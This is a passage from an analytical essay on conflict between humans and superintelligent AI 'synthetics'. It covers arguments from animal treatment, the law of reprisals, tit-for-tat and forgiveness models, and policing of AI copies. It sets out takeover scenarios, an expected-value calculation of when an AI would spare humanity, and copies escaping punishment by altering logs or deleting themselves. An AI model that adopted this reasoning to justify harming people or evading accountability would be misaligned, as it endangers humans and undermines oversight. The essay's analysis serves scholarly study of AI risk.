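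Someone who accepts the consequences is a harder case for the rule. Kowalik describes "virtuous tyrants", who think domination is admirable and respect each other's attempts to enslave or kill them. He replies that they contradict themselves, because anyone who acts values their own ability to act, and the tyrants endorse its destruction. This argument may work against most humans, who cling to their freedom whatever they profess, but it is less convincing against a synthetic that would willingly give way to a better successor. The philosopher R. M. Hare used the term "fanatics" for people who accept their own principle even when it condemns them, and he admitted that an appeal to consistency alone cannot refute them.

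### What the use of animals would license

The best-known form of the moral claim starts from how humans treat animals. In premises, it runs:

1. Humans may kill and confine animals for food, research and convenience.
2. What permits this is that humans are far more intelligent.
3. A reason that permits one being to do something permits any other being in the same position to do it.
4. A synthetic being could be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above animals.
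5. Such a being may therefore kill and confine humans for its own purposes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it, as almost everyone does, has to give up a premise. Vegans usually give up premise 1. If premise 1 is false, humans have been doing wrong, but nothing follows about what a synthetic may do to them.

People who want to keep eating meat usually give up premise 2 and look for another justification. The most common is that humans may favour their own kind, but the same rule would allow synthetics to favour theirs. A religious believer might say that God gave humans a dignity that doesn't depend on their abilities. That would give people moral protection from any being, however clever, but it would restrain a synthetic only if the synthetic believed it too.

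Others reject premise 4, or at least the idea that more intelligence always brings more rights. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the main theories of why humans matter morally, which appeal to the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, to reason, or to flourish through things like friendship and creative work. A being might have far more of any of these capacities than people do. But nobody thinks that a person has more rights because they feel joy and misery more intensely or reason better. There may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally, in which case superhuman beings would have the same moral standing as people.

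Schwitzgebel doesn't think this settles the matter. A being might exceed humans so far that it differed from them in kind. It might have equal standing in principle but such rich experiences that its interests usually outweighed human interests in practice, as utilitarians tend to put humans before mice. Or it might have some capacity that humans can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. People who think moral standing has several sources have no clear reason to assume that humans possess all of them.

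The threshold reply still seems the best available to a meat-eater, because people already accept it among themselves. Its weakness is deciding where to put the threshold. If people put it just below the least able human, a synthetic could just as easily put it above the most able. Drawing the line at the ability to understand and follow moral rules would be less arbitrary, and it would matter to synthetics too, since a being that can follow rules can also keep agreements. But babies and some people with severe disabilities fall below that line, so another principle is needed to cover them, such as Schwitzgebel's suggestion that they count because they belong to humanity.

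A difference in moral standing also justifies less than Premise 2 claims. Many people would save a child before a dog from a fire, but that doesn't entitle them to torture the dog. Even if a synthetic's life mattered more than a human's, it would follow only that rescuers should save the synthetic if they couldn't save both.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay justified killing by the danger a being poses instead of its intelligence. The reader argued that if a mutation turned cows into brilliant conspirators, people could rightly exterminate them, and could rightly destroy a threatening AI. This rule is disastrous when both sides apply it. If humans may destroy synthetics for being a threat, then humans are a threat to the synthetics, who may destroy them in turn, much as mutual fear produces an attack in Saklakov's model. The usual conditions on self-defence avoid this result. They require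 that the threat be real and imminent and that nothing milder would stop it, so neither side may attack on suspicion, and the two could coexist.

### From a shared rule to a right to retaliate

A synthetic cannot justify harming people as punishment by saying that it is only holding them to their own standard. If the standard is sound, people did nothing wrong by following it, and there is nothing to avenge. If the standard is unsound, the synthetic also does wrong by following it.

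The moral claim contains some truth. A slave owner whom pirates capture and sell into slavery has lost his standing to complain, but the pirates still wrong him, and anyone else may say so. Similarly, humans who had destroyed harmless machines would be hypocrites if they protested at similar treatment, but their children or another synthetic could protest without hypocrisy.

Retaliation against humanity also harms people who had no part in the wrong. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025), in a letter to future AIs, concedes that humans have often treated weaker life badly, but asks them to remember that many people, living and dead, have opposed slavery and factory farming. Few people have any say in how companies train or delete AI systems, so most could truthfully say they had no part in mistreating them. This defense is weaker for the treatment of farm animals, because most adults buy meat, but it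 still fully applies to young children, who are a large share of any population.

Synthetics would also not be the victims of what people do to pigs, though a third party can act for a victim. Courts do this routinely, and most people would approve of someone who broke into a burning barn to free the animals. But acting for a victim limits what the rescuer may do. A synthetic acting for pigs could close slaughterhouses, and would have to stop once they were closed. Taking the farmland for data centres would not help the pigs and would suggest another motive. Synthetics that people had enslaved would have a stronger case for using force, but only against those who were enslaving them or helping to do so.

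A judge who adopts a standard is bound by it too. Suppose a synthetic rules that whoever harms weaker beings loses all protection. If it then harms humans as punishment, it loses its own protection, because humans are weaker than it is. A state can imprison a kidnapper without becoming a kidnapper because it tries the accused, picks out the guilty person and acts to protect others. A synthetic that destroyed people wholesale would meet none of these conditions, so it couldn't claim that its punishment differed from the crime.

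### Would synthetics copy how people treat animals?

None of this would matter much to an AI that didn't care about arguments. The predictive claim is about what synthetics would do, and Butler and de Garis both relied on it when they forecast how machines would treat people from how people treat livestock and mosquitoes.

The usual reply is that an AI's values depend on how people make it. Bill Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* contrasts human motives, which evolved, with those of intelligent machines, which people can design. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations. If designers could reliably make an AI care about every weaker being, they could presumably make it care about humans directly, and people would be safe however they treated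 pigs. But if designers had no control over its values, there would be no reason to expect people's kindness to pigs to influence it either.

The reply is persuasive at those two extremes, but current methods fall between them. Developers can influence, but not dictate, what a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing. A model might learn a general principle, such as that the clever may use the less clever, more easily than the exception humans want for themselves. In that case, how people treat animals, and especially how they justify it, could matter.

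It is hard to say in which direction human writing would push a machine, because it contains slaughterhouse manuals and campaigns against slaughterhouses, defences of slavery and the arguments that defeated them. A machine that copied human conduct could copy only some of it, and the predictive claim gives no reason to expect it to choose the worst part. Bostrom adds that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at it. Such a machine might see factory farming as a mistake to avoid repeating, but it might not act on that insight, since it could know what is right without wanting to do it.

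A synthetic that copies human behaviour might also direct it at different kinds of target. Humans treat dogs, cows, wasps and washing machines very differently. Predicting how a synthetic would treat people requires knowing which of these it would think people resemble, and its reasons for that judgement might have nothing to do with intelligence.

Researchers could test the claim on a small scale by training two models on text that differs only in how strong characters treat weak ones, then comparing how the models treat weaker agents, including humans, in situations absent from their training. A difference would show that such models can copy this behaviour, but not that a far more capable system would keep the copied values once it could examine and change them.

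### Letters to future AIs

The strategic claim requires only that synthetics benefit from returning good treatment or from upholding a rule that protects the weak, even if they imitate nobody. Several writers have made this argument directly to AIs. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, and Chakrabarti's letter expands on it. He hopes an AI will read his letter in its training data before it becomes powerful enough to replace humans, though he admits that the attempt is probably quixotic.

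The letter assumes an AI that neither loves nor hates people, so most of its arguments appeal to self-interest. If the AI killed humanity and later regretted it, the act would be hard to undo, if it could be undone at all. The AI's designers may have hidden safeguards in it. It may be in a simulation meant to test its intentions. Another AI that does care about humans may be hiding nearby, and aliens may one day ask what happened to the species that built it. The AI also has reason to build a reputation for respecting others' property if it wants them to respect its own.

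These arguments work like insurance. Suppose an AI believes that it has a 90% chance of surviving whatever it does to people, and that sparing them would use 1% of its resources. Sparing them is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of survival by about 0.9 of a percentage point, and a few unlikely dangers might add up to that small increase. But if people needed a quarter of its resources, as in Mohseni's examples, sparing them would never be worthwhile. Even if it made survival certain, the AI's expected share of the resources would be 0.75, compared with 0.9 if it took everything and accepted the risk.

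The case for sparing people therefore gets weaker as the AI grows more secure, which is Seneca's problem of the man with no master. An AI that was 99.9% sure of its position wouldn't give up even 1% for safety. The dangers are also so speculative that they could be reasons not to spare people. Aliens might prefer an AI that dealt firmly with dangerous creators, and the people running a simulation might be testing for something else.

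Chakrabarti argues that an AI, however powerful, may have to create agents of its own and send them far away. Because nothing travels faster than light, it couldn't supervise them closely, and their goals might drift from its own. An AI that spared its creators would help establish a norm under which its own creations might spare it. The norm depends on nobody knowing who is last in line. An AI certain that it would never make anything able to threaten it would have no reason to follow the norm, and an AI that expected its successor to reason this way couldn't count on the norm for protection. Trade in Salib and Goldstein's model depends on the same kind of uncertainty.

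This norm would protect only creators. Pigs did not create humans, so factory farming doesn't breach it, and an AI could spare humanity under it without approving of how people treat animals. The norm would not protect the animals, or protect humans from an AI they had not created.

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that the universe may well contain beings far more powerful than humans, such as older civilisations, their superintelligences or the operators of a simulation. Bostrom calls these beings the cosmic host. They may have arrived at shared norms, either by agreement or through similar reasoning. He argues that humans have both moral and selfish reasons to build AI that would be a good citizen among them, and that people should approach them with humility, as newcomers.

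If these norms exist and protect the weak, an AI that wanted to be in good standing with the host would have a reason to treat people well, even if it were the strongest thing on Earth. But nobody knows whether the host exists or what it would want. Members that expected to meet stronger beings might favour protecting the weak, while the strongest members might not. The host might care more about whether humans release a dangerous AI than whether they are kind to a harmless one.

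Some of these writers also appeal to acausal reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, even if they can never communicate. If people and synthetics decided how to treat the weak by much the same reasoning, then people who chose to be kind would have grounds to expect kindness. The argument is weakest in assuming this similarity, since someone choosing what to eat probably doesn't reason the way a superintelligence would when deciding what to do with a planet.

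Most of this gives an AI reasons to spare humans regardless of what humans have done. That isn't enough to support the strategic claim, which is that good conduct by people makes a difference. Chakrabarti and his co-authors do commit themselves to treating kindly any AI that deserves moral concern and comes under their power, but they can't promise that the rest of humanity will do the same. Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest, more practically, that developers store enough information about today's most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later, so that a future society could make amends if people turned out to have wronged them.

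Good conduct is most likely to benefit a group when the two sides will keep dealing with each other and each can remember what the other did, as in the tit for tat strategy. It can also make people's promises easier to believe. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give rights to AIs that are still too weak to demand them relies on this effect. Both benefits shrink if the synthetics stop needing anything from humans. People may still have excellent reasons to treat weaker beings well, but it would be unwise to count on being treated well in return.

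### "You did the same" in the law of war

Enemies have long argued over whether one side's breach frees the other, and under international law the answer now depends on the rule. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. But the convention makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so an army may not shoot the prisoners it holds even if the enemy has shot prisoners.

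The reply "you did the same", used as a defence or as a licence, is called tu quoque, Latin for "you too". Its most famous test came at the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, where the Allies tried leading Nazis, including Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and then its navy. The judges found that he had broken a 1936 agreement by having neutral merchant ships sunk without warning inside zones Germany had declared. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written confirmation from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. A British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, also counted in Dönitz's favour.

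The Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had breached the law of submarine warfare, but in view of the Allies' actions they did not base his sentence on those breaches. They gave him ten years for other crimes. His lawyer, Kranzbühler, had argued that the conduct of the other navies showed how they understood the law, and was careful to say that this was not a tu quoque argument. The distinction matters for synthetics because if humans routinely destroyed machines on suspicion, this would be evidence that humans and machines shared no rule against it, but it would not excuse breaking a rule that both sides did accept, such as one against killing children.

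Nuremberg also shows that a hypocrite can be right. The Soviet Union, one of the four powers that supplied the judges, had itself invaded Poland in 1939. That was a good reason to try Soviet leaders too, but not to acquit the German ones. In 2000 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected outright the tu quoque defence, that the enemy had committed similar crimes, in the Kupreškić case, which concerned a massacre of Muslim villagers by Bosnian Croat forces. It held that most humanitarian law consists of absolute duties that don't depend on what the enemy does.

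The law does leave room for one kind of retaliation. A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally be illegal, which one side carries out to make an enemy stop breaking the law. It is lawful only under strict conditions:

- The enemy must already have committed a serious violation.
- The aim must be to make the enemy obey the law again, not revenge.
- Other means must have failed, and the enemy must have had a warning.
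- The response must be proportionate and must end when the violation ends.
- The decision must come from the highest level of government.

Some of these conditions come from the Naulilaa case. In 1914, before Germany and Portugal were at war, Portuguese soldiers in Angola killed three Germans after a misunderstanding that the arbitrators later blamed on a poor interpreter. German troops destroyed several Portuguese forts in response. The arbitrators ruled in 1928 that this was not a lawful reprisal, because the Portuguese had not broken the law, the Germans had not asked for redress, and the response was out of all proportion to the killings.

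Even when a reprisal meets all the conditions, the law limits whom it may target. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners of war, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, and a protocol of 1977 extended the ban to civilians in enemy territory. But the United States never ratified the protocol, and when Britain ratified it in 1998, it reserved the right to respond in kind to serious, deliberate attacks on its civilians.

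Events in 1942 show why states wanted the ban. After finding that British and Canadian raiders had tied up captured Germans, Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return, and Germany then shackled more. Hardly any of the shackled men had tied up anyone. Britain and Canada stopped after two months, but Germany kept prisoners shackled for about a year.

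The law on collective punishment addresses that last problem. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade penalties on a whole population for the acts of individuals, unless the population could be held jointly responsible. In March 1944 partisans in Rome killed 33 German policemen, and the Germans shot 335 men and boys who had not carried out the attack. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 removed the Hague exception, stating that no protected person may be punished for an offence he or she has not personally committed.

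A state can still owe compensation for what its officials did. Taxpayers who opposed the government then help to pay it, but they are not being punished for a crime. On the same principle, synthetics with a just grievance could demand reparations from humanity without treating each human as guilty.

States wrote these rules for humans, and synthetics are neither parties to them nor protected persons under them. Still, the rules show what bitter enemies have been able to agree on. An agreement between humans and synthetics to limit computing power could work like an ordinary treaty, which one side may suspend if the other cheats. A rule against killing people, or doing the equivalent to synthetics, would need to keep binding both sides after one had broken it, because that is when it matters most.

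### Are copies of one model answerable for each other?

The ban on punishing one person for another's offence assumes that we can easily tell one person from another. This may be difficult with copies of an AI model. Good noted in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and merge again. He thinks there may be no definite answer to whether it is one person or a hundred, and that people might count it differently for different purposes.

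Responsibility is one of those purposes, and it depends on how the copies are related to the offence. If a hundred copies carry out one plan together, they are all answerable, just as a hundred human conspirators would be.

Human law has never had to decide how to punish an offender that copies itself after the offence, because people can't copy themselves. Each copy would remember the act and have the intentions that led to it. If the copies went unpunished, an offender could escape by copying itself and deleting the original. But if a hundred copies each served the full ten-year sentence, one act would receive a thousand years of punishment. Dividing the ten years among them would leave each copy with about five weeks, which might be too short to deter an offender.

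A copy made before the offence is in a different position because, like an identical twin, it resembles the offender but didn't commit the act. It may be closer to the offender in character than any twin, and may have done exactly the same in the same circumstances, but courts don't punish people for what they would have done in somebody else's place.

What one copy does can nevertheless be strong evidence about the others. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw. With the flaw, any copy would commit an offence half the time in a particular situation. Without it, only one copy in a thousand would. If a single copy then commits the offence in that situation, the chance that the model has the flaw rises to about 98%, and the chance that the next copy would also offend rises from about 5% to 49%. One soldier's crime is much weaker evidence about other soldiers,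 because they have different parents, upbringings and beliefs.

Whether one offence suggests a flaw shared by all copies depends on how many of them faced the same situation. If ten thousand did and only one offended, a shared flaw that makes copies offend about half the time is almost ruled out, since it would have produced about five thousand offences. Someone who hears of one shocking case and doesn't ask how many copies behaved well could wrongly conclude that they all have the flaw.

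Evidence of a shared flaw can justify precautions against every copy of a model without making the other copies guilty. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019 after two crashes because the aircraft shared a design. Withdrawing every copy of a dangerous model could be reasonable for the same reason. But if the copies have interests of their own, they would find it hard to distinguish permanent deletion from a collective death sentence. Pausing them, checking for the flaw, and restarting those that are sound or have been repaired would meet the same need for safety.

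This argument would be weaker if synthetics used it against humans, because people aren't copies of each other, so one person's cruelty is weak evidence about a stranger. Where copies share property, a court could also hold the group responsible for a member's act without treating every copy as guilty. It could fine their common fund, as it fines a company for what one employee did at work, and let the copies decide how to police each other.

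## How retaliation between groups escalates or stops: the models

In the shackling dispute of 1942, each government retaliated for the other's last move, and more and more prisoners were shackled. Responding in kind can also keep two sides at peace for years. Whether it leads to escalation or peace depends largely on what happens after a mistake and whom each side blames for it.

### Why tit for tat can keep the peace

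In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, mutual peace gives each player 3, mutual attack gives each 1, and a lone attacker gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Two rational players who meet only once will therefore both attack, although peace would give both more. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton asked what happens when the same two players keep meeting and neither knows which meeting will be the last. They concentrated on tit for tat, a strategy that keeps the peace at the first meeting and then copies the other player's previous move.

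Suppose synthetics play tit for tat and humans are considering a single attack. Humans would get 5 in that round instead of 3. The synthetics would retaliate in the next round, and if humans didn't attack again, they would get 0 instead of 3 and peace would then return. The attack gains humans 2 now and loses them 3 in the next round, so they don't benefit if the chance of another round is at least two in three. Attacking in every round is no better, because humans would get only 1 a round after the first.

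Axelrod had already run two tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly, and tit for tat won both. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, but it won because it did fairly well against almost every opponent. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that later research complicated this result and found other strategies that compete with tit for tat. Tit for tat also can't make peace with an enemy that never stops attacking, and if both sides always attack, neither gains by stopping alone.

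Axelrod's best-known historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for months often tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill. A unit that broke the arrangement could expect two or three shells back for each one it fired.

Synthetics might not reach such an arrangement on their own. Baumann explains that most conventional methods of training an AI by reward ignore how other players will change their behaviour in response. An AI trained this way can easily learn the immediate gain from an attack, but has more trouble learning the damage to later cooperation, which is indirect and slow to appear. It could end up in a feud it would have avoided if it had understood the game.

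### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat works badly when accidents happen. Suppose both sides play it and a synthetic weapon fires by mistake. In the next round, humans retaliate, while the synthetics copy the humans' earlier restraint and don't attack. In the following round, the synthetics retaliate and the humans hold back. The two sides then take turns attacking, and each averages 2.5 points a round.

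A second mistake might end the feud if the side whose turn it is to attack holds back. But it is just as likely to make things worse, because the side whose turn it is to hold back may attack instead. In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the game's four outcomes, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3. Making fewer mistakes delays this drop but doesn't change the long-run average. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average if one move in 100 goes wrong, and after about 5,000 if one in 10,000 does.

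The remedy is to forgive some offences at random, so that the other side can't predict which attacks will go unpunished. If a side forgives a share f of offences, an attacker still gains 2 at once but loses 3 only when the victim retaliates, so the average loss is 3(1 − f). Attacking brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − f) is at least 2, so a side can forgive up to a third of offences. This assumes that another round is practically certain. If the chance of another round is only 90%, the limit is about 26%.

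When both sides forgive a third of offences, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 and so on) before peace returns. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, each side averages about 2.97 points a round. More forgiveness would end feuds sooner but would also invite attacks. An enemy that attacked every other round would average 3.25 points against a side that forgave half of all offences, more than it would get from peace.

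The less harm a side can do by retaliating, the less it can forgive while still deterring attacks. If human retaliation reduced the synthetics' payoff by only 2.5 instead of 3, humans could forgive no more than a fifth of offences. If it reduced the payoff by less than 2, a single round of retaliation wouldn't deter an attack even if humans forgave nothing. They would have to retaliate for several rounds, which would make every accident more destructive. The extreme case is a grim trigger, in which a player never makes peace again after one offence. Baumann argues that cooperative AIs should avoid this and punish proportionately.

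Feuds could also end sooner if the side that made the mistake accepted one act of retaliation without answering it. This works for an accident that both sides recognise, such as the misfired weapon. It doesn't work if humans wrongly blame synthetics for a power cut, because the synthetics will then see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

### When the players are groups

The models so far treat each side as a single player that controls everything done in its name, but few groups have that control. Once, when German shells landed during a quiet spell in the trenches, a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology to the British, blaming the Prussian artillery so that they wouldn't hold his own unit responsible.

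In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), James Fearon and David Laitin modelled this problem for ethnic groups. Members of two groups meet and can cheat each other. People know how members of their own group have behaved, but they can't tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by a member of the other group therefore knows the offender's group, but not which person to blame.

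Fearon and Laitin found that peace between such groups can rest on either of two expectations. People may expect any offence to set off a spiral, in which the victim's group treats everyone in the offender's group as an enemy, and fear of this deters them from offending. Or they may expect in-group policing, in which the victim's group overlooks the offence and leaves the offender's own group to find and punish the culprit.

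Peace kept by fear of reprisals and peace kept by in-group policing look the same until somebody offends. Suppose that each member of a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing an offence in any round, despite the fear of reprisals, and that any offence leads to reprisals against the whole group. A group of 1,000 would get through a round without an offence about 90% of the time, a group of 10,000 about 37% of the time, and a group of 100,000 about once in 22,000 rounds. With in-group policing, the group of 10,000 would have to punish about one member per round, and everyone else could carry on as before.

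Fear of a spiral of retaliation is therefore a poor basis for peace between large groups, and synthetics could be a very large group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. If each of a million copies had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of committing an offence in a given round, they would commit about 100 offences per round, even if nearly all of them wanted peace.

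One way to prevent the spiral is to tolerate a few offences. If the other side ignored up to four offences a round from a group of 10,000, ordinary offending would provoke reprisals only about once in 270 rounds. Like forgiveness between two players, this tolerance can be abused, because a hostile group could make a few deliberate attacks every round and pass them off as ordinary crime.

These figures assume that members offend independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. At the opposite extreme, a shared flaw makes all 10,000 copies offend together in one round out of 10,000 and never in the others. Rounds with no offences are then far more common. In-group policing works well against a few bad individuals, but it fails completely against a shared flaw because no sound copies are left to police the rest.

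### Could each side police its own members?

A group that polices itself has to be able to find its offenders and be willing to punish them, and the other side has to believe that it does. Medieval England had such a system, frankpledge, which put most men into groups of about ten. If one committed a crime, the others had to bring him to court or pay a fine. This worked because neighbours knew each other and couldn't easily move away.

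Humans have police and courts, so they could probably find many of the people who attacked synthetics, but getting humans to punish them is a bigger problem. Companies may legally delete their own AIs, so synthetics that regarded deletion as killing would see humans letting killers go free. A hacker who destroyed synthetics in another country might also go unpunished if his own government approved of the attack. Humanity has no single authority that could hand over every offender, and synthetics might not understand, or care, that one state can't arrest people in another.

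Synthetics might be better at finding offenders, because software can log everything each copy does. But a copy might alter its logs or delete itself after the offence, and some harm has no single culprit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that groups of AIs could develop dangerous goals or abilities that nobody can attribute to any one of them. If a thousand copies each did something harmless and the combination shut down a hospital, a search for the guilty copy would find nothing. The group could still pay compensation or change how its members work together.

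Goldstein suggests that AIs could use cyberattacks to punish other AIs that broke their rules, and might raise money for their own police forces. The forces he describes would protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and rogue AIs. In-group policing would also require them to act against AIs that harmed humans, which their own members might see as a poor use of the money. He adds that such forces might grow strong enough to resist small states. A police force that strong would also look like an army and might frighten humans into attacking it, even though it could prevent spirals.

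Humans also couldn't easily check that the police had done their job. If synthetics reported that they had deleted an offender, a copy might still exist elsewhere. Inspectors with access to the hardware could reduce this doubt, though synthetics would have the same reasons as states to keep inspectors out.

An outside authority might do the policing if neither group could. Baumann tested a small version of this idea by adding a "planning agent" to games between artificial learners. The planner observed their actions and gave them extra rewards and penalties, which it chose by predicting how the learners would adjust. In simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the learners came to cooperate, whereas without the planner they mostly learned to attack. Some of these games stayed cooperative after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others it had to keep intervening, though less and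 less often. In a more complex game, training took more than 100,000 episodes and didn't reliably produce cooperation. The planner also had a power over both learners that no existing body would have over humans and synthetics.

### When an act has no counterpart

Policing is meant for crimes by individuals. If one side as a whole attacks, the other must decide what counts as an equal reply. Goldstein argues that tit for tat makes sense only if each side can do something analogous to what the other has done. He takes this from Thomas Schelling, who asked whether a side that suffers a new kind of attack can answer "in kind", or whether the equivalent step is unavailable or meaningless. In 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that in a nuclear war the United States should target enemy forces, not civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.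 This offer had value to the Soviet Union because it also had cities that could be attacked.

Synthetics may have no cities, no civilians and no one to hold hostage. Suppose they killed a thousand people and humans deleted a thousand running copies of synthetics in reply. If the copies were restored from backups an hour later, the synthetics would have lost only an hour. Deleting the last stored version of a single model might be much closer to killing, even if only one copy of it had been running. The two sides could therefore easily disagree about how severe a reply was.

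Retaliation doesn't have to resemble the offence. Courts punish burglary with prison, and a threat to cut off electricity could deter an attack on a city if synthetics needed the electricity badly enough. But a matching reply is clearer, because the other side can see what it is for and that it is over. Suppose each reply intended to settle matters has a probability m of looking like a new attack and provoking another reply. The average number of replies is then 1/(1 − m), which is 1.25 when m is 20% and 10 when m is 90%. The lack of counterparts could make m large, but retaliation would still be possible, although Goldstein sometimes seems to imply otherwise.

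Goldstein suggests creating the missing counterparts by clearly distinguishing civilian from military AIs, and perhaps by giving AIs bodies, so that both sides would have "literal skin in the game". A body would help only if losing it mattered to the AI, which again depends on whether the AI has backups. The civilian label would be more useful, but a software update might turn a civilian system into a military one in minutes. Training human civilians as soldiers takes months, and an enemy can usually watch it happen.

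### Matching effort and matching harm

Two sides that agree on which acts correspond may still disagree about how much retaliation is equal. A version of this problem arises in Baumann's proposal for "gradual tit for tat", in which players can cooperate by degrees. Each player gives the other's welfare a weight between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (valuing it as highly as its own). A player with a weight of 0.3 would give up 1 unit to save the other from losing 5 (0.3 × 5 = 1.5), but not to save it from losing 3 (0.3 × 3 = 0.9). Each player then tries to match the weight the other seems to use.

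A player can estimate that weight from the other player's actions or from its own results. To judge by actions, it has to know how the situation looks to the other player. It can ask what it would have done in the other's place if the two are alike, but if they are very different, it may mistake a friendly act for a hostile one. Judging by results avoids that problem, but a player may blame the other for its own bad luck. Baumann describes both methods but does not test the strategy.

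Whether a side matches its opponent's actions or their results matters more when one side fights more efficiently than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one unit of effort does 1 unit of harm when humans use it and 10 when synthetics do. Humans start the conflict with 1 unit of effort, and each side then matches either the effort its opponent just used or the harm its opponent just did.

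| Synthetics match | Humans match | Harm to synthetics in cycles 1, 2 and 3 | Harm to humans in cycles 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Harm | 1, 10, 100 | 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Effort | Effort | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Harm | Harm | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Harm | Effort | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 |

In the top row, synthetics answer 1 unit of human effort with 1 unit of their own, which does 10 units of harm. Humans match that harm, which takes them 10 units of effort. The synthetics then match that effort and do 100 units of harm. Violence grows tenfold in every cycle, yet each side can truthfully claim that it has only returned what it received. If both sides match effort or both match harm, violence stays level. If synthetics match harm and humans match effort, it dies down.

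Each side is tempted to pick the rule that allows it the larger reply, and if both do, they end up with the explosive combination in the top row. The synthetics can do ten times as much harm if they match effort instead of harm, and the humans can use ten times as much effort if they match harm instead of effort.

Forgiveness isn't enough to stop this. If each side forgives a third of offences, a feud has a 4/9 chance of surviving each full cycle, but a feud that survives grows tenfold, so the average amount of violence still rises about 4.4 times per cycle. Most feuds end early, and the few that continue become enormous. If the sides always retaliated but scaled down their replies, each would have to use less than about 32% of the force its own rule allowed for violence to shrink.

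The growth would soon reach a limit, because by the fourth cycle humans would need 1,000 times their original effort. Unlike Lanchester's laws, the illustration also leaves out the fighters each side loses. The time available to stop the feud would depend on who makes the decisions. Three cycles might take months if humans debated every reply, but could take minutes if they let machines choose their replies. Goldstein notes that people make more errors when they have to decide quickly.

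### Agreeing on a measure of parity

Matching effort or matching harm would at least stop a feud from growing, but matching effort leaves humans with ten times the harm that synthetics suffer. It also gives synthetics a stronger deterrent, so they might refuse to give it up. Matching harm has the practical advantage that the rule stays the same when efficiency changes. If synthetics went from ten to twenty times as efficient as humans, matching harm would still hurt both sides equally, while matching effort would hurt humans twice as much as before.

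To answer harm with equal harm, the two sides would need a common way to compare deaths, injuries, deleted copies and lost computing time. Leo Szilard's price lists, in Goldstein's version, are a crude attempt at this. Both sides would have to accept the list, since a list published by one side alone would only be a set of threats. Each side would also have reason to exaggerate how much its own losses hurt.

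Honesty about losses and gains might not be enough. Baumann points out that two sides can know each other's payoffs perfectly and still disagree about what is fair. Suppose a settlement creates 10 units of benefit, of which humans can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method, picks the division with the highest product of the two gains, which here is 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which leaves humans with about 3.3 and synthetics with about 6.7. Both methods are reasonable, but a side that expected the one giving it more would feel cheated if the other were used.

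The two sides would also need a shared record of who did what, including which act came first, and a way to correct it. Suppose each side tries to inflict as much harm as it suffered but overestimates its own losses by 20%. If each retaliates once per cycle, violence grows by 44% per cycle and reaches about nine times its original level after six cycles. A neutral assessor could prevent this if both sides accepted its figures.

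States have done something similar. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built raiding ships for the Confederacy, among them the *Alabama*, which captured or sank dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 five arbitrators in Geneva ruled that Britain, though it had not carried out the raids, had taken too little care to stop the ships from leaving its ports. They ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million, which it did. The case nearly collapsed because the Americans had also wanted compensation for the raiders' part in prolonging the war, a claim the arbitrators excluded. They could settle the rest in dollars because both countries already used money to value ships and cargo. Humans and synthetics would be more likely to have a shared unit of value if they were already trading with each other.

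## What studies of people show about revenge between groups

Without a shared measure of harm like the one the *Alabama* arbitrators had, people tend to inflict more than they suffered, even when they are trying to be fair.

### Why a fair reply is too strong

In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor began each trial by pressing on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. Each volunteer had instructions to press back with exactly the force they had just felt, and didn't know what the other had been told. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. After eight turns it was more than 13 times as strong as at the start.

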